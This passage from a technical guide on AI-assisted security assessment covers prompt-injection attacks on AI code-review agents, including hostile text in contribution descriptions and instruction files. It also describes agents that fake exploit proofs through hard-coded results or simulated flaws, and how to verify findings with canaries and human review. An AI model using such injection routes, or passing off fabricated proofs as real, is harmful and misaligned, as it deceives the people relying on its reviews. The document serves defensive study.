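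### Protective settings tested in GitInject

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) used temporary projects on GitHub itself to test agents that automatically review code contributions from strangers. Each of the four providers' agents was vulnerable to at least one serious attack.

The outcome depended partly on how the hostile text reached the model. Six of nine models resisted every attack placed in the description of a contribution. When the text was in an instruction file that came with the contribution, both attacks tested succeeded against seven of the nine, and only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both. A model's resistance to hostile text in ordinary data is therefore less useful if the surrounding tool presents such text as the owner's guidance.

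Isbarov and colleagues ran each attack five times. Five failed attempts are compatible with a success rate as high as 43%, so the two resistant models may not be safe. The researchers did not test newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, and the providers may have changed their tools after receiving the results.

The study then measured how several protective settings affected nine attacks and five ordinary review tasks.

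| Setting | Ordinary tasks completed, of 5 | Successful attacks, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 5 | 9 |
| Do not store the login token in the project folder | 5 | 6 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 | 5 |
| Remove files of the type that holds agent instructions | 4 | 3 |
| The three settings above together | 4 | 2 |
| Review contributions from trusted authors only | 4 | 0 |
| All four settings together | 3 | 0 |
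| Let the agent advise but not merge code | 4 | 9 |

Setting the login token option "persist-credentials: false" in GitHub's checkout step stopped three attacks without affecting any ordinary task. Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every project that uses that step, with or without AI. Restricting tools stopped the attacks that needed a shell but did not make the review itself more accurate.

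The trusted-author setting looks perfect partly because all nine attacks came from strangers, who are denied an automated review under this setting. It would not protect against a hostile instruction file that the project had already accepted, so the other settings remain useful. It is also uncertain how much each setting interferes with ordinary work, because the test included only five ordinary tasks.

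Simulated tests can make such settings look safer than they are. The researchers tried 69 possible attack routes, and 14 worked on GitHub. The best of three existing simulators missed ten of the 14, and the other two missed all of them, mainly because they did not reproduce details such as where the real system stores a login token. The payment company should therefore test its defences on an isolated copy of its own set-up, with harmless test text and fake credentials.

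### Checking the verdict by other means

Restricting permissions protects data and tools, but a model with no permissions can still give a wrong verdict. To check for this, the team can remove untrusted text, such as comments, documentation and agent instruction files, from a copy of the code, have a model analyze the copy in a new session, and compare the findings with those from the original. If the model rates the refund function safe only when this text is present, a person should find out why.

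The analyses can differ without an attack, because comments can contain true information that the model needs and identical runs can differ by chance. They can also agree when hostile text is present, because it can survive the removal. In both the Skynet sample and the false npm extension, the hostile text was an ordinary text value inside the program, which a tool that removes comments would leave in place. Removing every text value would eliminate more hostile text but might make the code impossible to understand. The method is also unsuitable for document reviews, where the supplier's own words are the evidence.

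Deterministic tools, which apply fixed rules and give the same answer for the same input, provide a check that persuasive text cannot influence. Cohen notes that the Shai-Hulud package had several warning signs that could be detected without a model. It ran a program during installation although it was supposed to contain only type definitions, it executed a long disguised string, and it depended on a component it had no reason to use. A scanner for such features should run beside the model, and the model should not be able to overrule its alerts.

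Fixed rules have gaps too. Vulnerability databases missed the false npm extension after its version number changed, because they had listed only the earlier release. Fixed rules are also poor at detecting missing permission checks, which is one reason to use a model. When the rules and the model disagree, the team should treat the finding as unresolved.

A model's refusal to assess a file should also be treated as unresolved. Cohen recommends sending the file to conventional analysis, an isolated test environment or a person. Text written to manipulate an AI reviewer is a reason for suspicion, whatever verdict the model gives. It does not prove that the file is malicious, since security projects and training documents may contain such text as examples.

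Filters that look for known attack phrases are a weak defence on their own, because an attacker can reword the text indefinitely. Suppose a filter catches 95% of attempts and each new wording has an independent 5% chance of passing. An attacker who submits 20 versions has a

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

chance that at least one passes. The other attempts would on average produce about 19 alerts, so the filter is much more useful if somebody responds to the first. But an attacker who can buy access to the same model and filter may do the testing elsewhere and submit only the version that works.

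Clearly marking outside text as data can also reduce the risk. David C advises caution about suppliers who claim their product can "stop" prompt injection, and prefers those who can explain how their product reduces it.

### Approving and recording actions

Any action that could do serious harm, such as changing network rules, publishing a comment that may contain private data, or merging code, should require a person's approval. The approval screen should show the exact command, its destination and the data it would send. A summary by the model that read the hostile text could be misleading, because the text that influenced the action could also influence the summary.

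GitInject illustrates how the protection offered by human approval depends on what the person approves. If a maintainer must approve each run before the agent starts, refusing prevents the attack, but approving exposes the agent to it again. If the agent can only advise and a person decides whether to merge, no code enters the project automatically, but the advice may still be wrong.

The team can also use the logs it keeps for tracing missing context to detect an attack, provided they include failed tool calls. David C points out that such calls can reveal an attacker who is still refining an attack. For the payment service, an agent reviewing a supplier's policies has no reason to request a password file or contact an unfamiliar website. An ordinary program can block such a request, stop the run and keep the document the agent was reading, so a person can examine it before anyone relies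 on the review.

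## Confirming findings by reproducing them

The most direct way to check a finding is to carry out the attack on a copy of the system and see whether it works. Nobody had to do this before the fabricated SQLite records received critical scores. How much a successful attempt proves depends on who decides that it succeeded and how closely the copy resembles the real system.

### Turning a claim into a test

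Suppose the model reports that a customer of the payment service can read other customers' statements by sending a file name that leads to another folder. The assessor first writes down that a request with customer A's login should return customer B's statement. A vaguer claim, such as "the download function is exploitable", would let almost any odd response pass as confirmation.

The model then supplies a reproducer, here a single web request. The team runs it on an isolated copy of the service with the versions and settings from the snapshot, invented customers, and no connection to production or the internet. The isolation protects real customers if the attack works, and it protects the team because a program written by a model may do something unexpected.

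Before the test, a separate program writes a long random string, which testers call a canary or a flag, into customer B's statement. The program then sends the request and searches the reply for the string. The model has not seen the string and could not realistically guess it, so if the reply contains it, the request must have reached the statement.

Other effects need other checks. The table shows those used by Antiproof, a system from the University of California, Berkeley (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, *Antiproof*, 2026).

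| Claimed effect | What the checking program prepares | When it accepts the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Running commands on the server | A script on the server that writes a secret to a file | The file contains the secret |
| Reading a forbidden file | A file that contains a secret | The proof returns the secret |
| Making the server contact an internal address | A listener inside the network, and a secret for the model to send | The listener receives the secret from the server, not directly from the model |
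| Getting past a login | A program in front of the protected pages that returns a secret to anyone who arrives without logging in | The secret appears in the proof's output |
| Making the service unavailable | A test of whether the service still responds | The service crashes, stops responding or never finishes |

These checks test what the attacker gains, regardless of which coding mistake allowed it, so a team can carefully review a few checks and reuse them for many findings.

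### Why the model's own account does not count

An agent with a shell can run the attack itself and report that it worked, but that report is also model output, with the same weaknesses as the original finding. *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, Dolan-Gavitt's talk at the 2025 Black Hat security conference, showed an agent that tried to confirm a flaw by running commands. Because of a quoting mistake, it read the password file on its own machine instead of the target's. Dolan-Gavitt recommended having ordinary code check the agent's evidence. He works for XBOW, which sells automated penetration testing, so he had a commercial interest in that method.

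A model can also write a test that produces the expected result without triggering the vulnerability. *PoC-Gym* (2026) uses models to generate exploits for Java programs. In a trial on 20 known vulnerabilities, the models frequently wrote exploits that looked valid when they ran, but some had the result hard-coded or only simulated the flaw. The system therefore records which code runs and compares it with the known location of the vulnerability. For a new finding, a team can compare the code that runs with the location the model named.

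The checking program can have loopholes too. XBOW's check for cross-site scripting, an attack that runs a script in a visitor's browser, opened a web address from the agent and waited for a certain pop-up message. The agent supplied an address that was itself a script, so the browser showed the message even though the target had no flaw. Dolan-Gavitt considers secrets fairly robust against such tricks because the agent has to obtain a string it cannot predict.

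### Timing a delayed reply

Some successful attacks return no data. In one form of SQL injection, the database runs the attacker's text as a command, but the web page looks the same as usual. The attacker can still detect that the command ran by including a delay in it and checking whether the response takes longer.

In Dolan-Gavitt's example, the agent claims to have found such a flaw, and the checking program requires two requests from it, one that should make the database wait one second and another that should make it wait five. The agent tailors them to the page, for instance by encoding the text as the page expects. Independent code then sends both requests and times the replies. If the flaw is real, the second reply should take about four seconds longer.

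A busy server or network can also delay a reply. The timings below, in seconds, are invented examples for two pages of the payment service. The search page has the flaw, and the login page does not.

| Round | Search page, 1 s request | Search page, 5 s request | Difference | Login page, 1 s request | Login page, 5 s request | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 5.4 | 4.1 | 0.3 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
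| 2 | 1.2 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 5.9 | 5.3 | −0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 4.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 |

Both pages would seem vulnerable from round 1 alone, and neither would from round 4 alone. Over all five rounds, the median difference is 4.1 seconds for the search page and zero for the login page, so repeating the test separates the search page's flaw from noise.

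The number of rounds that must agree determines which errors remain. Suppose one request in ten stalls for about four seconds, independently of the others. On the safe page, a round falsely indicates a flaw when only the five-second request stalls, which happens 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of the time. On the vulnerable page, a round misses the flaw when only the one-second request stalls, which is equally likely.

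| Rule for accepting the flaw | Safe page wrongly accepted | Real flaw rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One round shows the difference | 9% | 9% |
| At least three of five rounds show it | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| All five rounds show it | 0.0006% | 38% |

Requiring all five rounds almost eliminates false alarms but loses more than a third of the real flaws. A busy period can slow several requests in a row, so the program should spread the rounds out and vary the order of the two requests. It should also choose which delays to insert, because an agent could otherwise submit a request for a page that is slow for an unrelated reason, such as compiling a large report.

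XBOW's *Why LLMs Hallucinate Vulnerabilities* describes a case in Z-Push, an open-source program that synchronises email with phones. An agent suspected SQL injection because of unusual behaviour at login. XBOW's system compared delayed requests with inputs known to be safe, and reported the flaw only after the delay proved consistent.

The same trade-off appears in checks that don't involve time. To prove that an attacker can read any file on a server, a checker could require one request that returns the password file. According to Dolan-Gavitt, this produces more false alarms than requiring a script that returns whichever file the checker specifies. But the stricter check misses more real flaws, presumably including those that expose only certain files.

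### A harmless input and a repaired copy

A reproducer may cause the expected effect for a reason other than the reported flaw. Two further runs can reveal this, one with a harmless input and one on a copy of the software with the flaw fixed. The effect should disappear in both.

In *From Runnable to Verifiable*, Chen (2026) applied these tests to a published benchmark of 102 cases, each pairing a known vulnerability with a script meant to reproduce it. Of the 30 cases that could be judged on a repaired copy, 20 still produced the claimed signal. Of the 19 tested with a harmless input, seven still produced the signal, nine did not, and three gave no usable result. Only two cases passed every test.

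One script meant to reproduce a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, caused a clean crash and seemed to be a clear success. But it had called a function with an empty value, which also crashes the repaired version. The real attack uses a malformed network message. The script contained the comment "simulate vulnerability".

The scripts' built-in checks accepted 60% of the real reproductions and rejected 45% of the false ones, which is little better than guessing. Chen's study is an exploratory, single-author preprint and its figures come from one benchmark, so the rates may not apply elsewhere. The OpenSSL case still shows why a crash on the vulnerable version is weak evidence by itself.

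A new finding has no official fix yet, so the payment company's developers can write a provisional one, such as rejecting slashes in file names, and run the reproducer before and after the change. If the reproducer still returns customer B's secret after the change, either the fix or the explanation of the flaw is wrong.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The US defence research agency DARPA required systems to prove their findings to score in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. In the final, systems from seven teams worked for about 143 hours without human help on open-source projects in which the organisers had planted 63 vulnerabilities. To score for finding one, a system had to submit an input that made the program crash or otherwise behave abnormally, and the organisers ran that input themselves. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) later analysed the final in *SoK*, using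 the teams' code and the organisers' records.

Submissions that failed reduced a team's score. If *r* is the share of accurate submissions, the organisers multiplied the score for each challenge by

1 − (1 − *r*)⁴.

The loss was negligible at 90% accuracy, about 6% at 50%, and about 13% at 40%. The formula tolerated occasional errors but discouraged teams from submitting every suspicion. The company Theori earned more points than Trail of Bits before penalties, but a 16.3-point deduction dropped it to third place, behind Trail of Bits.

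The systems found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA originally reported that 70 had been planted, but later corrected the number. The systems also found real vulnerabilities that nobody had planted, 18 by DARPA's count and 25 by Zhang and colleagues'. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the finalists found 83 vulnerabilities in follow-up work that ended in March 2026.

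These results are now mainly of historical interest because the systems used models from 2025 or earlier. An ordinary fuzzer, a program that feeds software large numbers of altered inputs, could find 34 of the 63 planted flaws under laboratory conditions. But the teams' mistakes in checking their proofs are still instructive. One flaw caused a crash only on the second run. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, but some systems ran theirs once, got no crash and discarded valid proofs. Only a particular error detector could detect another flaw, a number too large for its assigned space, and only one team handled it successfully.

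Proofs were less useful for rejecting false alerts. The organisers sent the teams 13 scanner alerts, five of them false. Systems that relied on matching alerts to proofs could confirm real alerts but had no evidence for calling an alert false. The winning system also mistakenly matched proofs to two of the false alerts. A system that asked a model to judge the alerts got ten of the 13 right.

A reproducer is also an incomplete test of a repair. Zhang and colleagues tried two repair agents on the same flaws and had people inspect the results. They found that 20 of Claude Code's 53 repairs and 26 of the other agent's 57 were wrong despite passing all the automatic tests. Some prevented the crash without correcting its cause. Both agents used a model from February 2025, so current agents may do better.

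### Results from 2026

Antiproof tests whether a flaw makes the program fail and whether it gives an attacker something useful. Shakevsky and colleagues ran it on 50 widely used open-source projects containing 136 million lines of code, at a cost of $2,828.

| Stage | All 50 projects | FreeBSD | OpenBSD | vLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious places in the code | 17,574 | 3,828 | 4,118 | 251 |
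| Proofs that the program fails | 1,212 | 180 | 190 | 56 |
| Proofs that an attacker gains something | 510 | 3 | 65 | 49 |

Across all projects, 42% of the flaws that made a program fail also passed the stricter test. The share was under 2% for the operating system FreeBSD and 88% for vLLM, which runs language models. If a team stopped after showing that a flaw made the program fail, the share of its findings that were serious would therefore vary widely between projects.

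Not all of the 510 accepted proofs have been independently confirmed as vulnerabilities. Shakevsky and colleagues chose 100 findings for manual review and disclosure, but they do not state how many of the 100 were correct. They had received 12 CVE numbers when they published. They also reviewed the test environments by hand, because an unreliable environment makes a proof unreliable.

Outside judges have confirmed a large share of findings from some other systems. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review with several authors from NIST that has not yet been peer reviewed, collects such results. Independent firms had confirmed 90.6% of 1,752 assessed findings from Anthropic's Mythos Preview by May 2026. As of mid-2025, software owners on HackerOne had judged 72% of 886 closed reports from XBOW's agent to be genuine, well short of the "zero false positives" in the title of Dolan-Gavitt's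 talk. Both figures measure precision, not recall.

### What a reproduction leaves open

A crash may have no effect on security. Many of the reports that curl's maintainers classed as ordinary bugs came with working reproducers. Even a proof that an attacker can read files may show behavior the owner intended. Dolan-Gavitt's example is home storage devices whose web pages deliberately give users access to every file. The assessor still has to compare the result with the product's documentation and decide who the attacker would be.

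The copy may lack a protection that production has. If the team tests the program that downloads shop logos without its network policy, the program will reach the internal refund server and the checker will correctly record a success, even though the same attack fails in production. Other weaknesses in the copy can also produce false successes. Dolan-Gavitt advises testers to change default passwords first, because otherwise many apparent successes come from an agent logging in as the administrator. The team should list the differences between the copy and production beside each confirmed finding.

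Some flaws have no obvious signal. If one shop employee can open another's sales report, the server behaves normally and returns a valid page. Whether this is a flaw depends on who is supposed to see the report, so a person has to decide that and place a secret where only permitted users should be able to read it. XBOW's researchers did this in Redmine, a project management program, and their agent found a way around its permission rules.

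Business rules present a similar difficulty. Suppose a customer requests two refunds for the same payment at almost the same moment and receives both. A checker can easily detect this if someone has written down the rule that total refunds must never exceed the payment. Without that rule, it records two successful refunds. If the finding is a missing policy, such as having no procedure for staff who leave, a checker has nothing to run.

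A failed reproduction does not prove that the code is safe. The copy may have the wrong version or lack a necessary setting, the flaw may appear only occasionally, or the model may refuse to write an exploit. Suppose a finding has a 50% chance of being real, the team can reproduce 70% of real findings, and the checker never accepts a false one. After a failed attempt, the finding still has a 23% chance of being real, by the same calculation as for a clean assessment. The payment company should therefore mark a serious finding that it cannot reproduce as unresolved and have someone read the code.

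### Tracing claims in document reviews

A document review has no attack to repeat, so the nearest equivalent to reproducing a finding is to trace every claim to the exact passage that supports it and check that the passage was in force on the date of the assessment.

The team first splits each draft finding into single claims, because a sentence such as "the supplier encrypts its backups and tests them monthly" can be only partly true. For each claim, the model must cite the document, version and page, and quote the exact words. An ordinary program searches for the quote in the collected file. A person, or a different model that has not seen the original reasoning, then reads the passage with its surrounding text and decides whether it supports the claim. The table shows how a team traces four claims about a supplier on 1 March 2026.

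| Claim | What the search finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier tests its backups every month | "Backups are tested regularly", in the current policy | Not supported, because the policy gives no interval |
| It encrypts its backups | The quoted words, in a policy replaced in January | Check the new policy |
| It deletes customer data after 90 days | The quoted words, in a clause that covers only trial accounts | Not supported for the payment company |
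| It reports security incidents within 24 hours | No match | Check the page by eye for scanning errors, then reject if the words are absent |

The program can catch the last error but not the misreadings in the first and third rows. Lbath and colleagues divided the work similarly in their review. AI agents read 1,100 sources, rated the ability of each system described, and quoted a sentence to support every value. A script found 99.6% of the quotations word for word in the sources. Two of the researchers then checked the ratings, which the agents had based on the quotations and other evidence. For the 119 entries they kept, they agreed with 107 (90%) of the agents' ratings of how independently a system had worked, and the other 12 needed correction.

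A finding that something is missing cannot be confirmed by quoting a passage. If the model reports that a supplier has no policy on lost laptops, the team should record which documents it searched, which search terms it used and which files contained no readable text. It can then ask the supplier for the policy. If the supplier sends one dated after the assessment date of 1 March, the original finding was correct at the time, and the new policy belongs in the next assessment.

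## Human review and what the report may claim

Reproducing an attack shows that a flaw exists in a copy of the system. A person still has to decide how the company should respond, which often depends on facts that aren't in the snapshot. Many assessment teams also rely on a human reviewer to catch errors that earlier checks missed, so reviewers' reliability matters.

### Decisions that depend on the company

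Suppose the team has confirmed that a shop employee can refund the same payment twice by sending two requests at once. The right response for the company may depend on facts like these.

| Decision | Relevant fact outside the snapshot | Who is likely to know |
|---|---|---|
| Does the flaw matter to this company? | Only 12 shops can issue refunds without a second approval | The operations manager |
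| Does another control compensate? | An accountant compares refunds with payments every evening | The finance team |
| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | A repair now would interrupt refunds in the busiest week of the year | A director with authority to accept the loss |
| Was the scope right? | A contractor's server handles a third of all refunds | The staff who manage the contractor |

The accountant's comparison is a compensating control, a measure that limits the harm from a flaw without removing it. A model would probably rate the flaw too high if it had no information about the comparison, but might rate it too low after reading about the comparison in a policy, because the accountant may no longer make it. The reviewer should ask for the comparison records from the last few evenings.

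A company can write some of this knowledge down for a model. *Agents vs. agents* describes a system that the software company Elastic built to triage vulnerability reports from outside researchers. Several Elastic products send requests to other servers by design, which a general-purpose model can mistake for server-side request forgery. Elastic told its model to count such requests as a vulnerability only if they bypass a security control or if a user without administrator rights can trigger requests that should be off limits. It also gave the model the share of past reports that Elastic had accepted for each type of flaw, which improved accuracy more than any other change.

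Accepting a risk takes authority as well as knowledge. An AI model could not answer to customers for a loss, even if it had every relevant figure. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (PCI Security Standards Council, 2025) provides guidelines for people who assess businesses that handle payment cards, and leaves several such tasks to humans. Under these guidelines, AI should not decide whether a business meets a requirement, interpret complex requirements, carry out on-site inspections or authorise the release of a report.

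### How well reviewers correct a model's errors

At a CREST roundtable in Abu Dhabi in February 2026, a participant said, "The AI guard rail is me." How well a human reviewer works as a safeguard depends on how independently they judge the AI's output.

In the first section's example, a model flagged 60 of the payment service's files, and 24 were vulnerable and 36 were safe. Suppose a reviewer who studies a file independently is right 90% of the time. The reviewer would accept about four of the 36 false findings and keep about 22 of the 24 real ones, for a precision of 86%. If the same reviewer accepted the model's claim without studying the file in 30% of cases, they would accept about 13 false findings, and precision would fall to 63%. In both cases, the six vulnerable files that the model didn't flag would remain undetected.

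Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over one's own judgement or other evidence. A reviewer may confirm a false finding because the model's explanation is convincing, or close a real alert because the model labelled it noise. In aviation and medical experiments, people, including experienced professionals, sometimes followed wrong automated advice even when they had the information to correct it. The size of the effect may not carry over to security reviewers, because they work with different evidence and often have more time than a pilot.

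There is little direct evidence from security work. Elastic compared its system's recommendations with decisions its staff had already made on 764 reports, and 85% of the recommendations matched. The comparison measures how often the system's recommendations match decisions people made without it, not what people do after reading a wrong recommendation.

Even as a measure of the model, the 85% is hard to interpret. Elastic says its analysts spend most of their time on reports they close without accepting a vulnerability. If they closed 75% of the 764 reports this way, a program that rejected every report would score 75%. On an earlier sample of 300 reports, the system's precision rose from 52% to 68% over five rounds of adjustment, so about a third of its acceptances were still wrong. Elastic also tuned its rules on its full collection of more than 3,300 reports, which probably includes the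 764. Elastic acknowledges that performance on new reports matters more.

Elastic argues that the system's accuracy affects efficiency but not safety, because a person reviews every report before the company acts on it. That is true only if reviewers catch nearly all errors. Elastic wants its engineers to reach a decision in a few minutes instead of the usual 30 to 60, and they cannot repeat the whole analysis in that time.

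Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners* provides some evidence that people catch errors that AI models miss. The company asked Claude to judge 523 findings that Claude had produced. Claude confirmed 1.1%, about six, and marked 73% as needing more analysis. A panel of three models from different companies confirmed 14.9%, about 78 if it judged the same findings. Security engineers then reviewed the panel's results and concluded that half of the findings it had let through were false. Contrast gives no error rate for the engineers, however. Specialists also disagreed often in the US Inspector General's severity test, so human judgement is an imperfect standard.

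A modest experiment could directly test whether a model's wrong verdicts mislead reviewers. A team could take findings whose correct answers it knows, show some reviewers a wrong verdict from the model and others no verdict, and compare their error rates. If wrong verdicts raised the error rate from 20% to 35%, the team would need about 140 judgements in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At 30 minutes per judgement, the two groups together would take about 140 hours. The team would need more judgements if each reviewer made many of them, because one person's errors tend to resemble one another.

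### Judging first and planting known errors

Reviewers can reduce automation bias by reaching their own verdict before they see the model's. Elastic uses this order for its second model, which rates a report's severity before reading the first model's rating. Elastic considers the wording of a report the biggest source of wrong triage by both people and AI. In more than 30% of analyses, early versions of its system adopted the reporter's language without checking it independently.

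For the payment service, the reviewer could at first receive only the file, the line and the suspected type of flaw. The reviewer would write down a verdict with reasons, and only then see the model's explanation and severity rating. A second person would settle any disagreement. Being asked about a particular line already suggests that something is wrong with it, so the team should mix in some places that the model called safe. Reviewing those places might also reveal a vulnerability that the model missed.

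This method saves the reviewer little time, so the team may have to reserve it for the findings where a mistake would do the most damage and for a random sample of the rest.

The team can measure how often reviewers accept errors by planting findings it knows are false. If it plants 20 and a reviewer accepts six, the estimated rate is 30%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. A test of this size can reveal a serious problem but can't measure it precisely. The team should also plant real vulnerabilities, presented as if the model had judged them safe, because wrongly closing one may do more harm than investigating a false alarm.

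Planted false findings should resemble the model's real errors, since reviewers would reject an absurd one too easily. Errors from earlier assessments are a good source. Reviewers should know that the team plants false findings but not which ones they are, and the team must remove them all before it writes the report.

Reviewers also need the right expertise. Under the PCI guidelines, for example, a network engineer should check a network diagram that AI has drawn. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), from the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), gives similar advice on competence. It also suggests that tools show their reasoning and the information they considered, so that people don't misread the output. References help because a reviewer can open them. Without them, a fluent explanation may only make a wrong verdict more convincing.

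### What triage costs

Contrast also tested a simple scan with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on an application of 1.8 million lines. It took seven hours, cost $315 in model fees and produced 3,560 findings, 1,000 of them rated high severity. If an engineer spends 30 minutes judging each finding, the total is

3,560 × 0.5 = 1,780 hours.

At $72 an hour, this comes to about $128,000, roughly 400 times the price of the scan. It does not include any repairs.

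The total depends heavily on the time per finding. At ten minutes, the low end of Tencent's estimate for its own alerts, the cost would be about $43,000. At an hour, the high end of Elastic's range, it would be about $256,000.

A team that can't afford to review everything could start with the high-severity findings, with or without a random sample of the others.

| Findings reviewed | Hours | Cost | Left unchecked |
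|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,560 | 1,780 | $128,160 | None |
| The 1,000 rated high | 500 | $36,000 | 2,560, with no estimate of how many are real |
| The 1,000 rated high and 200 others at random | 600 | $43,200 | 2,360, with an estimate of how many are real |

The sample costs another $7,200. If six of the 200 (3%) turned out to be real vulnerabilities, the team would expect about 77 among all 2,560 lower-rated findings. Allowing for chance, the number could be from about 30 to 160. That would be a strong reason to review more of them.

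If the sample of 200 contained no real vulnerabilities, the 2,560 findings could still include as many as 37, because a sample that size would miss all 37 about 5% of the time. To reduce that limit to ten, the team would have to check about 660 findings, which takes 330 hours. A small random sample is therefore better at revealing a serious problem among the unchecked findings than at ruling one out.

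The sample also tests the severity ratings, which may be unreliable. Contrast found that its simple scan gave very different ratings to code that worked the same way. It describes two harmless SQL injection findings that were rated critical. In one, the supposedly dangerous text was a fixed value in the program that no user could change.

A more thorough scan can produce fewer findings without lowering the total cost. Contrast estimated from a partial run that a set of specialised agents would cost $43,000 to $107,000 in model fees for the same application, or $65,000 to $150,000 including triage. Contrast recommends monitoring running applications as the solution and sells software that does this, so it has an interest in making scans look expensive. The simple scan is also close to a worst case. In Li and colleagues' tests, people could have judged all of Codex's warnings in about 22 hours,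 at 30 minutes each.

### The case for more automation

People may not have time for the careful review that these methods depend on. Elastic received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026. Reviewing them at its usual pace would take 695 to 1,390 hours. Its system costs about $2 per report, or less than $3,000 for all of them. If the reports would otherwise go unread, even a flawed filter may help.

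The FRC similarly argues that, in audits, it may be reasonable to accept a higher risk of faulty AI output if the overall risk of a wrong audit is still lower than with the alternatives. For triage, this means comparing a model with what people could achieve in the available time, not with a perfect review.

Suppose a company has 500 hours to check Contrast's 3,560 findings, 100 of which are real vulnerabilities. The scanner rated 60 of the 100 as high severity. Reviewers who recognise 90% of the vulnerabilities they examine would confirm 54 by checking the high-rated findings. If another model re-ranked all the findings and placed 80 of the real ones among the first 1,000, the same reviewers would confirm 72 in the same time. The new ranking would leave 20 real vulnerabilities unreviewed, down from 40.

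How much time automation saves depends on the system. Contrast's panel confirmed or left unresolved about 72% of the findings. At that rate, people would still have to check about 2,560 of the 3,560, which would take 1,280 hours. Elastic's system rejects roughly 70% of reports during analysis. At that rate, about 1,070 findings would remain, which would take 535 hours if nobody reviewed the rejections. The two rates come from different material, and Elastic had adapted its rules to its own products over five rounds.

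At Elastic, a person makes the final decision on every report it receives, and the company says it is not comfortable letting AI close reports alone. Other companies seem more willing to automate where mistakes matter less. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%, New Study Finds* reports on a survey by Cobalt, a penetration testing company, in which 47% of organisations used automation for low-risk environments, up 22 percentage points in a year.

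For the payment service, software could reasonably close exact duplicates and findings about versions the company does not use, while a person checks a sample of those closures. A system with a good record on planted errors could also close low-severity findings on an internal test server. People should still decide whether to close serious findings and whether to accept a risk.

### Rules for payment cards, penetration tests and audits

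The PCI Security Standards Council, CREST and the FRC have published rules or guidance on the use of AI in professional assessments. The PCI guidelines apply to formal checks of businesses that handle card data, which could include the payment service. The FRC's guidance concerns financial audits, but auditors, like security assessors, have to reach a conclusion from evidence they cannot examine completely.

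Simpson (2026) announced on 28 July that CREST had added a section on responsible AI use to its general requirements and an annex on AI-enabled testing to its penetration testing standard. CREST emails the full text to people who complete a form, but its public principles give some idea of what it expects. IT Brief UK reports that they call for records that make AI use traceable, including documentation of validation and quality checks. CovertSwarm, a security testing firm that has endorsed the principles, says it tells clients where and how it uses AI, and with which tools.

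| | Payment card assessments | Penetration tests | Financial audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | A human assessor approves all AI output, and a qualified person who did not build the tool checks its accuracy | The principles call for documented validation, and CREST assesses firms that apply for the AI module | The firm tests each tool for its intended use, and the amount of human review depends on the results and the risk |
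| Disclosure | The assessor explains the use of AI and obtains consent before using it with the client's data | The principles call for openness with clients about AI use | In the FRC's example, auditors record the tool and its effect on their work in the audit file |
| Responsibility | The lead assessor and the assessment company | The accredited firm, which is subject to complaints and disciplinary procedures | The audit firm, which must maintain a system of quality management |

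In practice, PCI and the FRC differ most on how much AI output people must review. Under the PCI principle that a person approves all AI output, reviewing Contrast's 3,560 findings would take the full 1,780 hours. The FRC allows less review when a tool has performed well in tests and staff know how to use it, and suggests more when staff write their own prompts. The PCI approach is safer for a team's first assessment of the payment service, because the team has no results from similar code. The FRC's approach suits a narrow check that the team repeats every day and can test thoroughly.

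The PCI guidelines also cover clients that use their own AI to monitor compliance. If the payment company's tool reports that every administrator uses multi-factor login, the assessor cannot rely on that result and has to sample the evidence independently.

CREST's AI module is enforced more formally than a voluntary promise. CREST can act against accredited firms through its existing complaints and disciplinary procedures, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*. But the module is optional, and Infosecurity Magazine lists only ten firms in the first accredited group. A client therefore cannot assume that a CREST member has passed the AI assessment, and should ask.

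The FRC also warns that people can misuse a correct output. In its example, a tool finds and summarises the leases in a set of contracts, but an auditor mistakes the result for a summary of the full contracts and overlooks other obligations. A manager could misread a list of security findings in the same way.

### A limitation statement for the payment service

Many AI products carry a disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes, so check important information." This warning applies equally to every report and gives the manager no idea what to check.

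The notice on the web version of the FRC guidance is more useful because it tells readers which check is missing and where to find a reliable version. It says that an AI tool converted the page from a PDF, that nobody checked the result, and that readers should consult the PDF for the official text. A security report has no such original, so its limitation statement has to describe the work itself. The coverage record and the source dates supply most of the details.

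> We assessed release 4.2 of the payment service as it stood on 1 March 2026. We covered the payment code, the company's policies and its cloud account, but not the mobile app, which the company excluded, or the contractor's refund server, which was missing from the inventory. We did not examine 160 of the 1,200 code files, four of the 80 policies or nine of the 40 groups of cloud settings, and we draw no conclusions about them. In the code, we looked only for missing permission checks, injection flaws and access to forbidden files. We used Example Model 3.1, whose training data ends on 30 September 2025, with keyword and similarity search. Our copy of the public vulnerability records dates from 16 February 2026. The model produced 48 draft findings. Our reviewers confirmed 12, rejected 31 and could not settle five, which we list separately. We reproduced six of the confirmed findings on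 an isolated copy that lacked the production network rules, and confirmed the other six by reading the code, settings or policies. When we tested the reviewers with 20 findings that we knew to be false, they accepted two. This assessment expires on 19 April 2026, or earlier if the company changes login, payments, permissions or network rules, or if a new vulnerability record names one of its components.

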